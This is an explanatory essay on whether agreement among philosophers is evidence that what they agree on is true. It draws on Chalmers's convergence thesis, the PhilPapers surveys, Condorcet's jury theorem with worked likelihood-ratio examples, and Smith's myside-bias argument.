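# Agreement Among Philosophers as Evidence of Philosophical Progress

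## What it would mean for philosophers to converge

Philosophers have long judged the progress of their subject partly by how far they agree. Physicists around 1900 still disputed whether atoms exist. They no longer do, and most people take this as a sign that physicists found something out. But philosophers still argue about free will, the nature of the mind and what makes an action right, as they did in antiquity. Some of them conclude that philosophy has made little progress. Others answer that philosophers agree more than they seem to, or that agreement is the wrong measure of progress. Both sides have spent less time on the prior question of whether agreement among philosophers would be a good reason to believe what they agreed on.

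### Why philosophy has so little to check its answers against

Physicists can check a result by repeating the experiment, and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) traces the difference between these fields and philosophy to where their reasoning starts. Experimenters start from observations and mathematicians from axioms, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, and they reach strong and surprising conclusions from them. Philosophers have only argument, and a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion almost always contains a premise that an opponent can deny with few unwelcome consequences.

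According to the argument from evil, for example, a god of unlimited power and goodness would prevent terrible suffering, and since there is terrible suffering, no such god exists. Nobody seriously doubts that people suffer, but a believer can reply that God's power or goodness has limits, or that the suffering serves some purpose, and go on believing. Chalmers counts belief in a god without unlimited power or benevolence among the views that survive in this way. The argument removes a cruder form of theism but leaves what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", with each side now knowing which further commitments it has to take on.

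Scientists, like philosophers, can rescue a theory by adjusting the assumptions that connect it to the evidence. They often stop because they share standards for when a rescue has become untenable, whereas the standards philosophers share rule out much less. Findings from other fields have also done less to settle philosophical disputes than one might expect. A result in neuroscience bears on the nature of consciousness only through a further premise about how brains relate to experience, and philosophers usually dispute that premise about as much as the conclusion.

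Philosophers agree more readily on which theories to reject than on which to accept. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, noon. Her belief that it is noon is true and justified, yet she does not seem to know it. After Edmund Gettier published similar cases in 1963, philosophers almost universally accepted that knowledge is something other than justified true belief, but they still have not agreed on what it is.

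All this explains the appeal of expert opinion. Someone who cannot follow the physics can rely on physicists, who have checked their theory against measurements. Philosophers have no such measurements, so the judgement of people who have spent years on the arguments is almost the only outside sign that an answer is any good. Yet *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes philosophers as highly suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted, to the point that some have called the practice anti-philosophical. This suspicion is a problem for people who work on small questions. They mostly hope that their answers will add up to something larger, which is hard if nobody may build on a colleague's result without first re-arguing it.

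### Two older complaints

Arthur Lovejoy, an American philosopher and historian of ideas, asked whether constant disagreement was inevitable in philosophy in a presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association, published in 1917. He had watched competing forms of realism and pragmatism replace idealism, the doctrine that reality is fundamentally mental, in American departments. Lovejoy blamed his colleagues for confusing inquiry with edification. He wanted them to adopt shared, unambiguous terms, take problems one at a time, and compile a nonpartisan catalogue of every consideration that bears on each. He thought that philosophers cooperate mainly by objecting to one another, but he expected them all to accept the truth eventually.

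The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen wrote in *Quam dilecta* (1994), an essay for a collection on faith and reason, that philosophers do not agree about anything "to speak of". He was troubled by his own disagreement with David Lewis, whose ability he thought formidable. Van Inwagen believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Lewis understood every argument he could offer for this view and still rejected it. Van Inwagen asked how he could then regard himself as justified in believing it.

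That worry is about what one person may believe. Ten years later, van Inwagen complained about the whole discipline, in a passage that Chalmers takes as his starting point. He conceded that the research front of particle physics looks much like philosophy, with respected people disagreeing about fundamentals. But physicists also have a large body of settled theory, whereas the cutting edge of philosophy "is pretty much the whole of it".

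### Agreement, convergence and truth

In the modest sense sufficient for most of this debate, philosophers agree on a question when a majority of those with an opinion give the same answer. If 20 of 100 philosophers have no view on a thesis and 45 of the other 80 accept it, that counts as agreement, at 56%, even though most of the 100 do not accept it. Consensus requires near-unanimity, such as chemists have about the periodic table.

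Convergence is movement towards agreement over time, whatever its cause. If support for a thesis rises from 20% to 45% over a century, that is convergence, even though philosophers still don't agree. It can happen because a good argument persuades people or because everyone who dissented has retired.

Agreement is informative if it is more likely when the agreed answer is true than when it is false. Smith (2024) uses a similar idea in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, calling agreement "epistemically informative" if it provides a prima facie reason to think the agreed view correct, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. Smith objects that writers on philosophical progress have focused on whether philosophers agree and have hardly asked whether their agreement would be a reliable sign of truth.

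Whether philosophers agree, whether their agreement tracks truth, and whether philosophy progresses are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose every philosopher came to accept physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical, because departments had stopped hiring anyone who doubted it. A survey would find perfect agreement, but that agreement would be no reason to believe physicalism or to call its acceptance progress. Or suppose a small school worked out the right theory of mind in the 1930s but persuaded no one else. Chalmers allows that individuals or groups may have reached the truth in this way. A survey can show whether philosophers agree, but to judge whether their agreement tracks truth, we also need to know how they formed their opinions. Whether philosophy progresses also depends on what counts as progress. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton point out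 in *Thinking about Progress* that verdicts on philosophical progress vary widely, partly because people start from very different assumptions about what progress is.

### How much a verdict is worth

Even if philosophers tend to accept true claims, as Lovejoy hoped, their assent is not evidence that a claim is true if they are just as likely to accept false ones.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Take a panel of philosophers that approves 70% of the true claims it considers and 40% of the false ones:

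P(approval | true) ÷ P(approval | false) = 0.70 ÷ 0.40 = 1.75

If a panel judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and approves 70 of the true and 40 of the false, then 70 of the 110 approved claims are true. Approval therefore raises a claim's chance of being true only a little, from 50% to about 64%.

Approval multiplies a claim's odds by the same ratio whatever its starting probability. A claim with a one-in-five chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Approval raises them to 0.4375, a probability of about 30%, so the claim is still probably false even though the panel's approval is real evidence for it. The panel rejects 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a ratio of 0.5, so its rejection halves the odds.

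A panel can approve more claims without being a better guide to which ones are true. If its members approved 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, they would seem remarkably harmonious to an observer, but their approval would be only about 1.06 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, which makes it very weak evidence. If that ratio were exactly 1, even unanimous approval would be no evidence that a claim is true.

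Researchers can estimate both percentages for a medical test by trying it on people whose condition they know by other means. Nobody can test philosophers this way, because there is no list of philosophical claims already marked true or false. Anyone who claims that philosophers' agreement is or is not informative has to estimate the ratio indirectly, from how philosophers reason, how they influence one another, who enters the profession and what became of earlier agreements.

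### Chalmers's thesis

Chalmers gives the most exact statement of the complaint about philosophy. He thinks philosophy obviously makes some progress, and asks why it does not make more. His thesis, in which he defines nearly every word, is that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on their big questions.

The big questions are those that people in a field regard as big at a given time. For philosophy, he lists, among others, how mind and body are related, how we know about the external world, whether there is a god and whether we have free will. To measure convergence over a period, one takes the questions that were big when the period began. Using today's big questions would understate convergence, because a question counts as big partly because people disagree about it, and any that philosophers had settled since then would no longer be on the list.

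Collective convergence is the increase, from the start of the period to its end, in the degree of agreement on whichever answer is dominant at the end. For the degree of agreement Chalmers suggests some variant of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers use to see how far different people give the same answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It equals 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people disagree as much as would be expected by chance. He also suggests setting negative values to zero and squaring the rest, which favours near-unanimity. On the squared scale, a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.32, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.12.

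Convergence counts as "large" if it matches what the hard sciences achieved on their own big questions in the same period. The hard sciences are mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Chalmers leaves out psychology and the social sciences, which have arguably converged less, and takes no position on how philosophy compares with them.

Chalmers argues from two premises: there has been no large collective convergence on the big questions, and if there has been none, there has been no large collective convergence to the truth either. The second premise could be false, because "large" means large compared with science. If scientists had converged heavily on falsehoods, philosophers could converge less than scientists and still converge to the truth as much as they do. Chalmers thinks this unlikely. He answers the worry that most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false by arguing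 that the questions can be framed as choices between a few broad options, so a theory that is wrong in its details may still fall under the right option. He also has to assume, as Smith does, that philosophical questions have correct answers.

Chalmers has less evidence than he would like for the premise that philosophers have not converged. Ideally there would be surveys of philosophers, physicists and mathematicians from 1809 and 1909. The existing evidence comes from the PhilPapers surveys, which he and the philosopher David Bourget ran in 2009 and 2020. These asked professional philosophers which of several standard positions they accept or lean towards. The 2009 survey put thirty questions to the members of 99 leading departments, most of them in the analytic tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Only one question had an answer that drew more than 80% support.

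Chalmers also compares philosophy's record with that of mathematics. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count in 2014, they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and they have come close on almost none. The contrast is striking but somewhat unfair to philosophy, because Hilbert was choosing research problems that he hoped the new century would solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already lasted for centuries.

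A more serious objection is that philosophy's successes are no longer counted as philosophy. Physics and psychology were once parts of it, and when people find a reliable way to answer a group of questions, those questions tend to become a separate science. Chalmers accepts much of this, but he points out that it explains the lack of convergence on the remaining questions rather than refuting it. It also doesn't explain why these particular questions remain unresolved, when psychologists have had well over a century to settle how the mind relates to the body.

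Chalmers argues that convergence matters even if individual philosophers know the answers, because a community does not collectively know the answer to a question when its experts seriously disagree about it, and collective knowledge is a large part of what people admire in the sciences. He thinks other achievements are worth having too. Philosophers may understand a problem better, or see more of the possible positions, without agreeing on any of them.

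His argument puts little weight on agreement as evidence. If philosophers divide evenly between two incompatible answers, at least half of them are wrong, however they came by their views. But inferring that an answer is probably right because most philosophers accept it requires a likelihood ratio above 1, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. One view is that their agreement is evidence of truth, because many trained people are more reliable together than any one of them alone. Smith defends the opposite view for many philosophical questions, because people, including philosophers, do not weigh evidence impartially where they already have convictions. A third view is that philosophy can progress whether or not philosophers agree.

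The choice between these views now matters in practice. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions, but might build AI systems that build smarter ones, until some can answer them. If an AI system proposed an answer to the problem of free will, no experiment could test it, so people would want to know whether philosophers agreed. Their agreement might be informative if they had weighed the reasons for the answer. But if they had simply deferred to the system, they would have accepted a false answer from it just as readily, so their agreement would add no evidence beyond the fact that the system gave that answer.

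## The view that agreement among philosophers is evidence of truth

Someone can trust what most philosophers agree on without putting much trust in any one philosopher's judgement. If each member of a large group is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority can be right almost every time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem to this effect in 1785, and it is the best argument for treating agreement among philosophers as evidence.

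### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The competence condition is that each member has a probability above 0.5 of choosing the correct answer, though later versions require this only of the average. The independence condition is that, given the truth, one member's answer does not make another's more probable. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

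In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann compare the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. The coin can easily land on the wrong side twice in three tosses, but over thousands of tosses the share of correct results settles close to the coin's bias, so most will be correct.

If each person independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each person's chance is below 50%, larger groups are less likely to be right. At 45%, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time.

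If this argument worked, Smith explains, people could learn from philosophers who had not reached consensus, because even a slim majority would be informative. It would also make sense to want more agreement, because agreement would be a sign of truth, which is what people really care about. Smith goes on to reject the argument for many philosophical questions.

### A million to one for physicalism

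List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives a short formula for the likelihood ratio of a vote. It assumes that the voters are independent and equally competent whichever answer is true:

likelihood ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))^m

Here p is each voter's competence and m is the margin, the number of votes for an answer minus the number against. Each vote for the answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by p ÷ (1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel out and only the margin matters. Oddly, this makes a vote of 507 to 493 stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12, because the margin is 14 in the first case and 12 in the second.

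In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, as Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report, 900 respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 556 towards non-physicalism. Another 276 gave some other answer. Suppose that philosophers are barely better than chance on this question, with a competence of 0.51, and fully independent. The margin is 344, so the likelihood ratio is:

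(0.51 ÷ 0.49)^344 ≈ 950,000

That evidence favours physicalism by about a million to one. A reader who had thought physicalism had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true should now be about 99.9% sure of it.

Nobody seems to believe this, not even physicalists, who have gone on arguing with their opponents since the survey as they did before it. Bourget and Chalmers decline to offer their results as a guide to the truth, because it "is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth". But the arithmetic is correct, so the error must be in the assumptions.

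The vote is much more lopsided than the model predicts. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) point out in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that a vote is also evidence about how competent the voters are, and that a margin far from what the assumed competence predicts is a reason to doubt the model. If physicalism is true and competence is 0.51, the model predicts that about 743 of the 1,456 philosophers who took a side would favour it. The actual figure was 900, more than eight standard deviations higher. If physicalism is false, the model predicts about 713, which is even further from the actual figure.

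Assuming that votes are independent, a 62% vote for physicalism fits best with a competence of 0.62 if physicalism is true, or 0.38 if it is false. It fits both possibilities equally well, so we cannot tell from the vote which is actual. The calculation favours physicalism so heavily only because it assumes that competence is not below 0.5. Romeijn and Atkinson's model makes the same assumption, since it restricts competence to values between 0.5 and 1.

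Suppose someone is 90% sure that philosophers' competence on this question is 0.51 but allows a 10% chance that it is 0.49, whichever view is true. The likelihood ratio then falls from about a million to about 9. If the person thinks the two levels of competence are equally probable, the ratio is exactly 1 and the survey provides no evidence. Adding voters does not help, because the ratio cannot exceed the odds the person gives to philosophers being better than chance.

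The formula also assumes that philosophers would be equally likely to judge physicalism correctly whether it were true or false. List shows that without this assumption, the strength of the evidence depends on more than the margin. If 80% of philosophers would accept physicalism if it were true and 49% if it were false, they would be better than chance in both cases. But a 62% vote for physicalism would then count heavily against it, because 62% is closer to 49% than to 80%.

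The most obviously unrealistic assumption is that philosophers reach their views independently. They teach one another and read many of the same books, so 1,456 answers provide much less evidence than 1,456 independent judgements would.

### How far the conditions can be relaxed

Mathematicians and political theorists have weakened Condorcet's conditions a good deal, which makes it harder to dismiss his argument as applying only to ideal voters. Guillermo Owen, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld showed in 1989 that members of the group can differ in competence. If their average chance of being right stays clearly above 50% and they vote independently, the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right. But when competence varies, a larger group is not always more reliable than a smaller one. When two people who are right 55% of the time join an expert who is right 80% of the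 time, the majority of the three is right only about 70% of the time.

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem in 2001 to questions with more than two possible answers. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If 1,000 independent voters each have a 40% chance of choosing the right answer and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the right answer is almost certain to come first, although most voters will be wrong. This suits philosophy, where many questions have several rival answers. In the 2020 survey, 37% of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology and 31% towards consequentialism. Under the theorem's conditions, even a lead this small could be evidence for virtue ethics. But which answer leads can depend on how the survey divides the options. "Non-physicalism", for example,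 groups people who think mind and matter are both fundamental with people who think only mind is.

Others have relaxed the independence assumption. David Estlund showed in 1994 that the theorem can still hold when some voters follow opinion leaders some of the time, since their influence has the same effect as making the group smaller. Smith describes the extreme case, in which 99 people out of 100 believe something only because the hundredth does, so their unanimous opinion is no stronger evidence than one person's. Krishna Ladha found in 1992 that when votes are correlated in pairs, the majority can still be more reliable than an individual if the correlations are weak enough.

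Smith thinks philosophers may well meet a relaxed condition of this kind. She cites Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, who argues that discussion among voters does no damage unless one of them chooses an answer just because another did. Philosophers seldom do that, because their journals publish original contributions, and nobody can produce one by simply following a leader.

This defence deals with copying, but people can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that votes also become correlated when they have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. Two philosophers who have never met may have studied the same thought experiments as undergraduates, and if those are misleading, they are likely to mislead both.

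If we hold the shared influences fixed, for example by considering only people who have read the same arguments, the remaining differences in their answers may well be independent. But the competence condition must then hold for every possible set of shared influences, including misleading ones, and it plainly doesn't. Dietrich (2008) concludes that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's conditions at once.

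Dietrich and Spiekermann later proved a theorem that avoids this dilemma by assuming only that shared influences lead people towards the truth more often than away from it. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but they do not become infallible. If the arguments that philosophers share favour the right answer on 70% of questions and the wrong answer on the rest, a profession of a million members would be right on about 70% of them. If it were equally likely to err whether a claim was true or false, its verdict would still be evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which is far more believable than a million.

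### The argument from expertise

To apply any version of the theorem, we need a reason to think that philosophers do better than chance at answering philosophical questions. The usual reason is that they spend years learning to assess claims and arguments, and it would be strange if they did no better than chance after that training. We trust experts in other fields for much the same reason.

But competence in Condorcet's sense means accuracy, and Smith points out that someone can be excellent at philosophy without being accurate. Logical skill, imagination and persistence can all be used to defend a false view. A course that teaches students to find the weak premise in any argument will help a physicalist and a dualist equally, and need not move either closer to the truth. Training makes doctors more accurate partly because they find out what happened to their patients, whereas philosophy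 students find out whether their teachers thought they argued well.

The argument also assumes that beginners are competent enough for training to make them better than chance. Someone who guesses on a two-way question has a competence of 0.5, but beginners in philosophy rely on intuitions, and if these are misleading on some question, their competence on it may be 0.35. Training that raised it to 0.45 would be an improvement, but if a large majority of the trained philosophers agreed on an answer, that answer would still almost certainly be wrong.

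Even if philosophers are right about most philosophical questions, they may not be reliable on a particular one. Dietrich and Spiekermann make the same point about courts, where judges may be right in most cases but wrong in most of those where a lying witness seems honest. Smith sees no reason to think that the evidence on philosophical questions is massively misleading, which is a fair reply to a general sceptic. Her own doubt about philosophers' competence comes from myside bias, the tendency to seek, produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

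### Agreement that goes unnoticed

A good track record would be a better reason to trust philosophers than their training alone. Philosophers are usually thought to have hardly any such record, and Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said he knew of no case in which a philosopher had solved a problem. Daniel Stoljar replies in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have solved some of their most famous problems.

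His main example is the mind-body problem as René Descartes posed it in the seventeenth century. Descartes identified matter with extension in space. He thought that we understand extension completely through geometry and can therefore see that thinking is something else, so the mind is not material. Later philosophers and scientists stopped identifying matter with extension. They came to regard matter as something that fills space, and what fills space is an open question that geometry cannot answer. So even if Descartes was right that thought does not depend on extension, it may still depend on matter.

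Stoljar says the same of David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that all observed emeralds have been green. Stoljar, following earlier commentators, takes this argument to assume that a premise supports a conclusion only if the premise logically guarantees it. Philosophers now generally reject that assumption, because a premise can also support a conclusion by making it probable.

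Both are what Stoljar calls boundary problems, in which three plausible claims cannot all be true. The first is that there is a limit on what can be true or reasonable to believe, the second is that a certain thing would exceed that limit, and the third is that this thing exists. In Descartes's case, the limit is that all truths depend on truths about extension, and truths about consciousness exceed it. Philosophers solved both problems by giving up the limit. Dellsén and colleagues describe a third case from Stoljar's work, the American philosopher W. V. Quine's problem about whether there are facts about what words mean. On Stoljar's account, philosophers solved it by denying that facts about behaviour would have to fix such facts.

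Stoljar thinks people overlook these successes because a new question usually takes the old one's name. Philosophers still discuss "the mind-body problem", but they now mean the question of how consciousness relates to the world that modern science describes. Because the name has stayed the same for four centuries, observers conclude that philosophers have made no progress. Dellsén and colleagues also quote the philosopher and novelist Rebecca Goldstein, who says that philosophical progress is "invisible because it is incorporated into our points of view".

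In *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, Bryan Frances finds hidden agreement among today's philosophers. He thinks that more than 90% of the relevant experts would accept many substantive claims, of three kinds. "Reasons" claims concern the support for a theory or the difficulties it faces, for example that dualists have trouble explaining how an immaterial mind could act on a body. "Basic" claims are so familiar that philosophers hardly notice them, such as that a belief can be reasonable and still be false. "Conditional" claims state what would be true if something else were. According to Daily Nous' *progress in philosophy* page, Frances has since compiled 200 facts that he says virtually all philosophers know and other people do not.

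He blames the PhilPapers surveys' picture of deep disagreement entirely on the choice of questions, and says physicists could easily draw up thirty questions that would divide them just as much. This is a good point about the surveys, but his figures for agreement are guesses, and fewer than 90% of philosophers would accept some of his conditional claims, such as the claim that if consequentialism is false, virtue ethics is true. A philosopher who has ruled out deontology can accept that, but about a third of respondents in 2020 accepted or leaned towards deontology.

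### From small questions to large ones

If philosophers agree on as much as Stoljar and Frances say, this might show that their methods work, and so give us some reason to trust them when they agree on something bigger. However, Frances says that agreement on his claims does not show them to be true, and he concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that had gripped philosophers in 1915.

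Much of the agreement he describes is on matters that philosophers can check. Anyone can work through a counterexample to a definition or see that an argument has a gap. Philosophers probably agree on these matters because they can check them, and that is also a good reason to trust them there. But that reason does not apply to questions they cannot check in this way.

Reasons claims are also limited because both sides of a dispute can accept them. Dualists and physicalists agree that dualism has trouble explaining how mind and body interact, but they disagree about whether this is reason enough to reject it. So philosophers could fully agree on the difficulties of every theory of mind and still have no reliable way of choosing between the theories.

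Stoljar's examples concern much bigger questions, but they give less support to philosophers' judgement than he needs. Scientists, guided by experiments, helped to change the accepted view of matter. Induction is a more purely philosophical case, but the main sign that philosophers have solved that problem is that they agree they have. Stoljar himself calls the rejection of Hume's assumption "pretty much an article of faith" in contemporary philosophy. He may well be right that Hume was mistaken, but anyone who cites the case to show that philosophers' agreement tracks truth already relies on that agreement to count the case as a success.

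Many of these agreements are also agreements to reject something. Stoljar replies that this is no defect, since the only way to resolve three conflicting claims is to give one up, and doing so can open up new possibilities. Rejecting a theory can even be evidence for its rivals. If exactly one of four equally probable theories is true, refuting one raises the probability of each of the others from 25% to about 33%. But philosophers seldom know that their list of theories is complete, and they often add to it after a refutation, as they did when they proposed many new definitions of knowledge after Gettier.

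## The view that agreement among philosophers is no evidence of truth

Smith accepts that philosophers may think independently enough for a jury theorem to apply to them, but she doubts that we can assume they are competent enough. Her argument has two premises:

1. For many philosophical questions, we lack good reason to think that philosophers' average competence exceeds 0.5.
2. If we lack good reason to think that a group's average competence on a question exceeds 0.5, the group's agreement on that question is uninformative.

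If both are true, philosophers' agreement on many questions gives us no reason, not even a weak one, to believe what they agree on. Smith argues that we cannot tell which questions philosophers are good at answering. She does not say that they do worse than chance, and she allows that some of them may know the answers.

### Why competence depends on where people start

Smith defends her first premise with psychological research on myside bias. In a classic 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. The students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters swapped the findings for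 half the students, so that neither method was always paired with the same result. Students on both sides found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and afterwards said they held that view more strongly.

Later work supports the main finding better than the claim that people became more extreme. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993 and found the same lopsided ratings, but attitudes measured before and after the reading showed little polarisation. In 2019, Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Liberals and conservatives both judged information more favourably when it suited their politics, though the average effect was modest (a correlation of about 0.25).

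Intelligence does not seem to protect people much from myside bias, so philosophers may be prone to it too. Keith Stanovich and Richard West told American students about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. When the car was German, 78% thought the United States should ban it. When it was a Ford, only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on college entrance tests were no less biased. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research of this kind in 2013 and found that the correlation between intelligence and myside bias was often low and in several cases "literally zero". Most of the participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But as Smith points out, students differ enough that some correlation should have appeared if intelligence protected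 people much.

Philosophers, unlike students, spend years looking for objections, including objections to their own views. That practice might reduce the bias, or it might only make them better at answering objections. Smith cites some evidence that intelligent people are better at justifying what they already believe, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

If philosophers mostly keep the views they start with, their competence depends on whether those views were right. Suppose 90% of them keep their initial answer to a two-way question, whether it is right or wrong, and 10% switch. If 70% start out right, their average competence after inquiry is:

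(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.66

If only 30% start out right, it is 0.34. We can't know which of these figures applies unless we already know the answer to the question. Smith sees no reason to think that philosophers are lucky enough to start out right on most questions, and thinks their initial opinions are more likely to be mixed.

But if initial opinions are mixed, myside bias is a poor explanation of agreement. In the same example, philosophers who start out evenly divided also end up evenly divided. If 80% of such a group now accept one answer, something other than loyalty to their first opinions must have moved them. It could have been a good argument or fashion, and the experiments do not show which. Myside bias explains agreement well only where most philosophers shared a view before they began, as they may have on some moral questions, and elsewhere it mainly explains why they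 continue to disagree.

### Questions on which few people have convictions

People are most prone to myside bias when they have strong convictions, so Smith considers whether philosophers' agreement might be informative on questions that few people care about in advance. Many people arrive at university with firm opinions about God, the good life or the proper role of government, but hardly anyone has them about the rules of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity.

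She makes a similar distinction between wide questions, whose answers affect many others, and narrow ones. Whether there are moral facts is a wide question. A much narrower one, which few people outside philosophy have ever thought about, is whether the deepest division in metaethics is over the existence of such facts or over whether to trust moral intuition.

Smith finds this partly plausible, but she doubts that it lets us pick out particular questions on which to trust philosophers. Students can become attached to a view early in their training, before they have seen much of the evidence. Their convictions about one question can also affect how they answer another. For example, someone with no opinion about the nature of causation may still reject a theory of causation because it implies that free will is impossible.

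She may be too pessimistic here. We can find out whether people have convictions about a question without knowing its answer. Researchers could ask students before their first philosophy course and again when they begin to specialise. This would not reveal every hidden conviction, but it would identify questions on which bias is unlikely to have much effect.

In another way, she is too generous. She says that if we have good reason to believe bias did not affect most philosophers' opinions on a question, we have reason to take their agreement as a sign of truth. But impartial people can still be incompetent. An unprejudiced jury may be unable to follow an accountant's testimony, and philosophers with no stake in a question may have no good way of answering it.

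### Converts and scientists

Some philosophers do give up views they cared about. Frank Jackson, for example, abandoned his own famous argument against physicalism. Smith replies that myside bias is only a tendency, so it makes such changes rare but not impossible. This reply is fair, and the modest effect found in Ditto's analysis supports it.

A more serious objection is that her argument would also discredit agreement among scientists. Smith agrees that scientists are probably as biased as philosophers, but she thinks their work leaves less room for bias. Scientists agree more about what counts as evidence, whereas philosophers dispute, for instance, whether intuitions about imaginary cases count. Scientists can also settle more of their questions by experiment. In the eighteenth century, most chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's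 experiments in the 1770s made this increasingly hard to believe. Many of phlogiston's defenders revised the theory to fit the new results, as we would expect from myside bias, but by the early 1800s the revisions had become too strained and chemists had abandoned the theory.

This explains why we can trust chemists but not why we can trust mathematicians, who run no such experiments. Chemists and mathematicians are both protected from bias because they can catch one another's mistakes, even in arguments for conclusions they would like to be true. Philosophers can catch invalid arguments, but they can seldom catch mistakes in the disputed premises that answers to the big questions depend on.

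Smith's reply also makes her case depend on how philosophers work as a group. The students in the death penalty experiment were not arguing with anyone, but philosophers publish for readers who are often biased in the opposite direction and eager to find a flaw. An argument that convinces these readers has passed a harder test than one that convinces only people who already agreed with its conclusion.

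### Whether competence must exceed 0.5

Smith says that the jury theorem gives conditions "necessary for agreement to be a reliable indicator of the truth", but the conditions are only sufficient. Agreement on a view is evidence for it whenever philosophers are more likely to agree on it if it is true than if it is false.

Take an unpopular claim that 30% of philosophers believe at the start. Suppose that philosophers who start with a true view keep it 95% of the time, and that those who start with a false view abandon it 15% of the time. They are all stubborn, but slightly more so when they are right. The share who end up accepting the claim is then:

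- if it is true: (0.30 × 0.95) + (0.70 × 0.15) = 0.39
- if it is false: (0.30 × 0.85) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.29

If the claim is true, philosophers' competence is only 0.39, so they fail Smith's condition and most of them get the question wrong. But one philosopher's acceptance is evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, because the chance of acceptance is 39% if the claim is true and 29% if it is false. Someone who knew these percentages could learn much more from a large survey by checking whether support was closer to 39% or 29%.

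Even when philosophers' competence is above 0.5, their agreement may not be evidence of truth, as one of Smith's examples shows. She suggests that philosophers may be highly competent on whether there is a world outside our minds, because most people believe in one before they study the question. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 79% of the 1,764 respondents with an opinion accepted or leaned towards the view that such a world exists and that we can know about it. If that view is right, the respondents' competence is 0.79. But if a powerful demon were producing all our experiences, as Descartes imagined, philosophers would have the same experiences and presumably give the same answers. Their agreement would be equally likely with or without the demon, so it is no evidence against the demon.

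Smith could repair her condition by averaging philosophers' competence over the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. In the example of the unpopular claim, the two figures are 0.39 and 0.71, which average 0.55. In the example of the external world, they are 0.79 and 0.21, which average 0.5. If both possibilities count equally, the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when one philosopher's acceptance is evidence for the claim. But this repair also changes the first premise, which now depends on whether philosophers would be more likely to accept a claim if it were true than if it were false. They might be, even on questions where bias leads most of them to the wrong answer.

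### Worthless evidence and evidence of unknown worth

Even with that repair, the second premise is doubtful, because a group's agreement may be worth something even if we have no good reason to trust the group. A thermometer that nobody has tested may be accurate, and if someone checks it against ice and boiling water, the readings it has already given may become useful.

Even if philosophers' reliability is merely untested, their agreement can still be no evidence for now. Suppose three philosophers, judging independently, all accept a claim, and we think their competence is the same whether the claim is true or false. If we treat every level of competence from 0 to 1 as equally probable, the likelihood ratio of their unanimous vote is exactly 1, as the second premise implies. If we follow Romeijn and Atkinson in ruling out competence below 0.5 and treat every level from 0.5 to 1 as equally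 probable, the ratio is 15. Whether the three votes are fairly strong evidence or none therefore depends on whether we can rule out that philosophers do worse than chance.

Most people's uncertainty is probably somewhere in between. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that philosophers' competence is 0.6 and a 40% chance that it is 0.4 hardly has good reason to think that it exceeds 0.5. Yet, as in the physicalism example, the likelihood ratio of a large independent vote can come close to those odds, which are 1.5 here. A ratio of 1.5 would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 60%. So the second premise is false as it stands. It holds when our uncertainty is evenly balanced between competence and incompetence, but when the balance slightly favours competence, agreement is weak evidence.

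Dietrich and Spiekermann write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that when we treat a group's competence as unknown, calling the group reliable describes our knowledge of it rather than the group. The same survey could therefore be good evidence for a historian who knew how philosophers' earlier agreements had turned out, and no evidence for someone who didn't.

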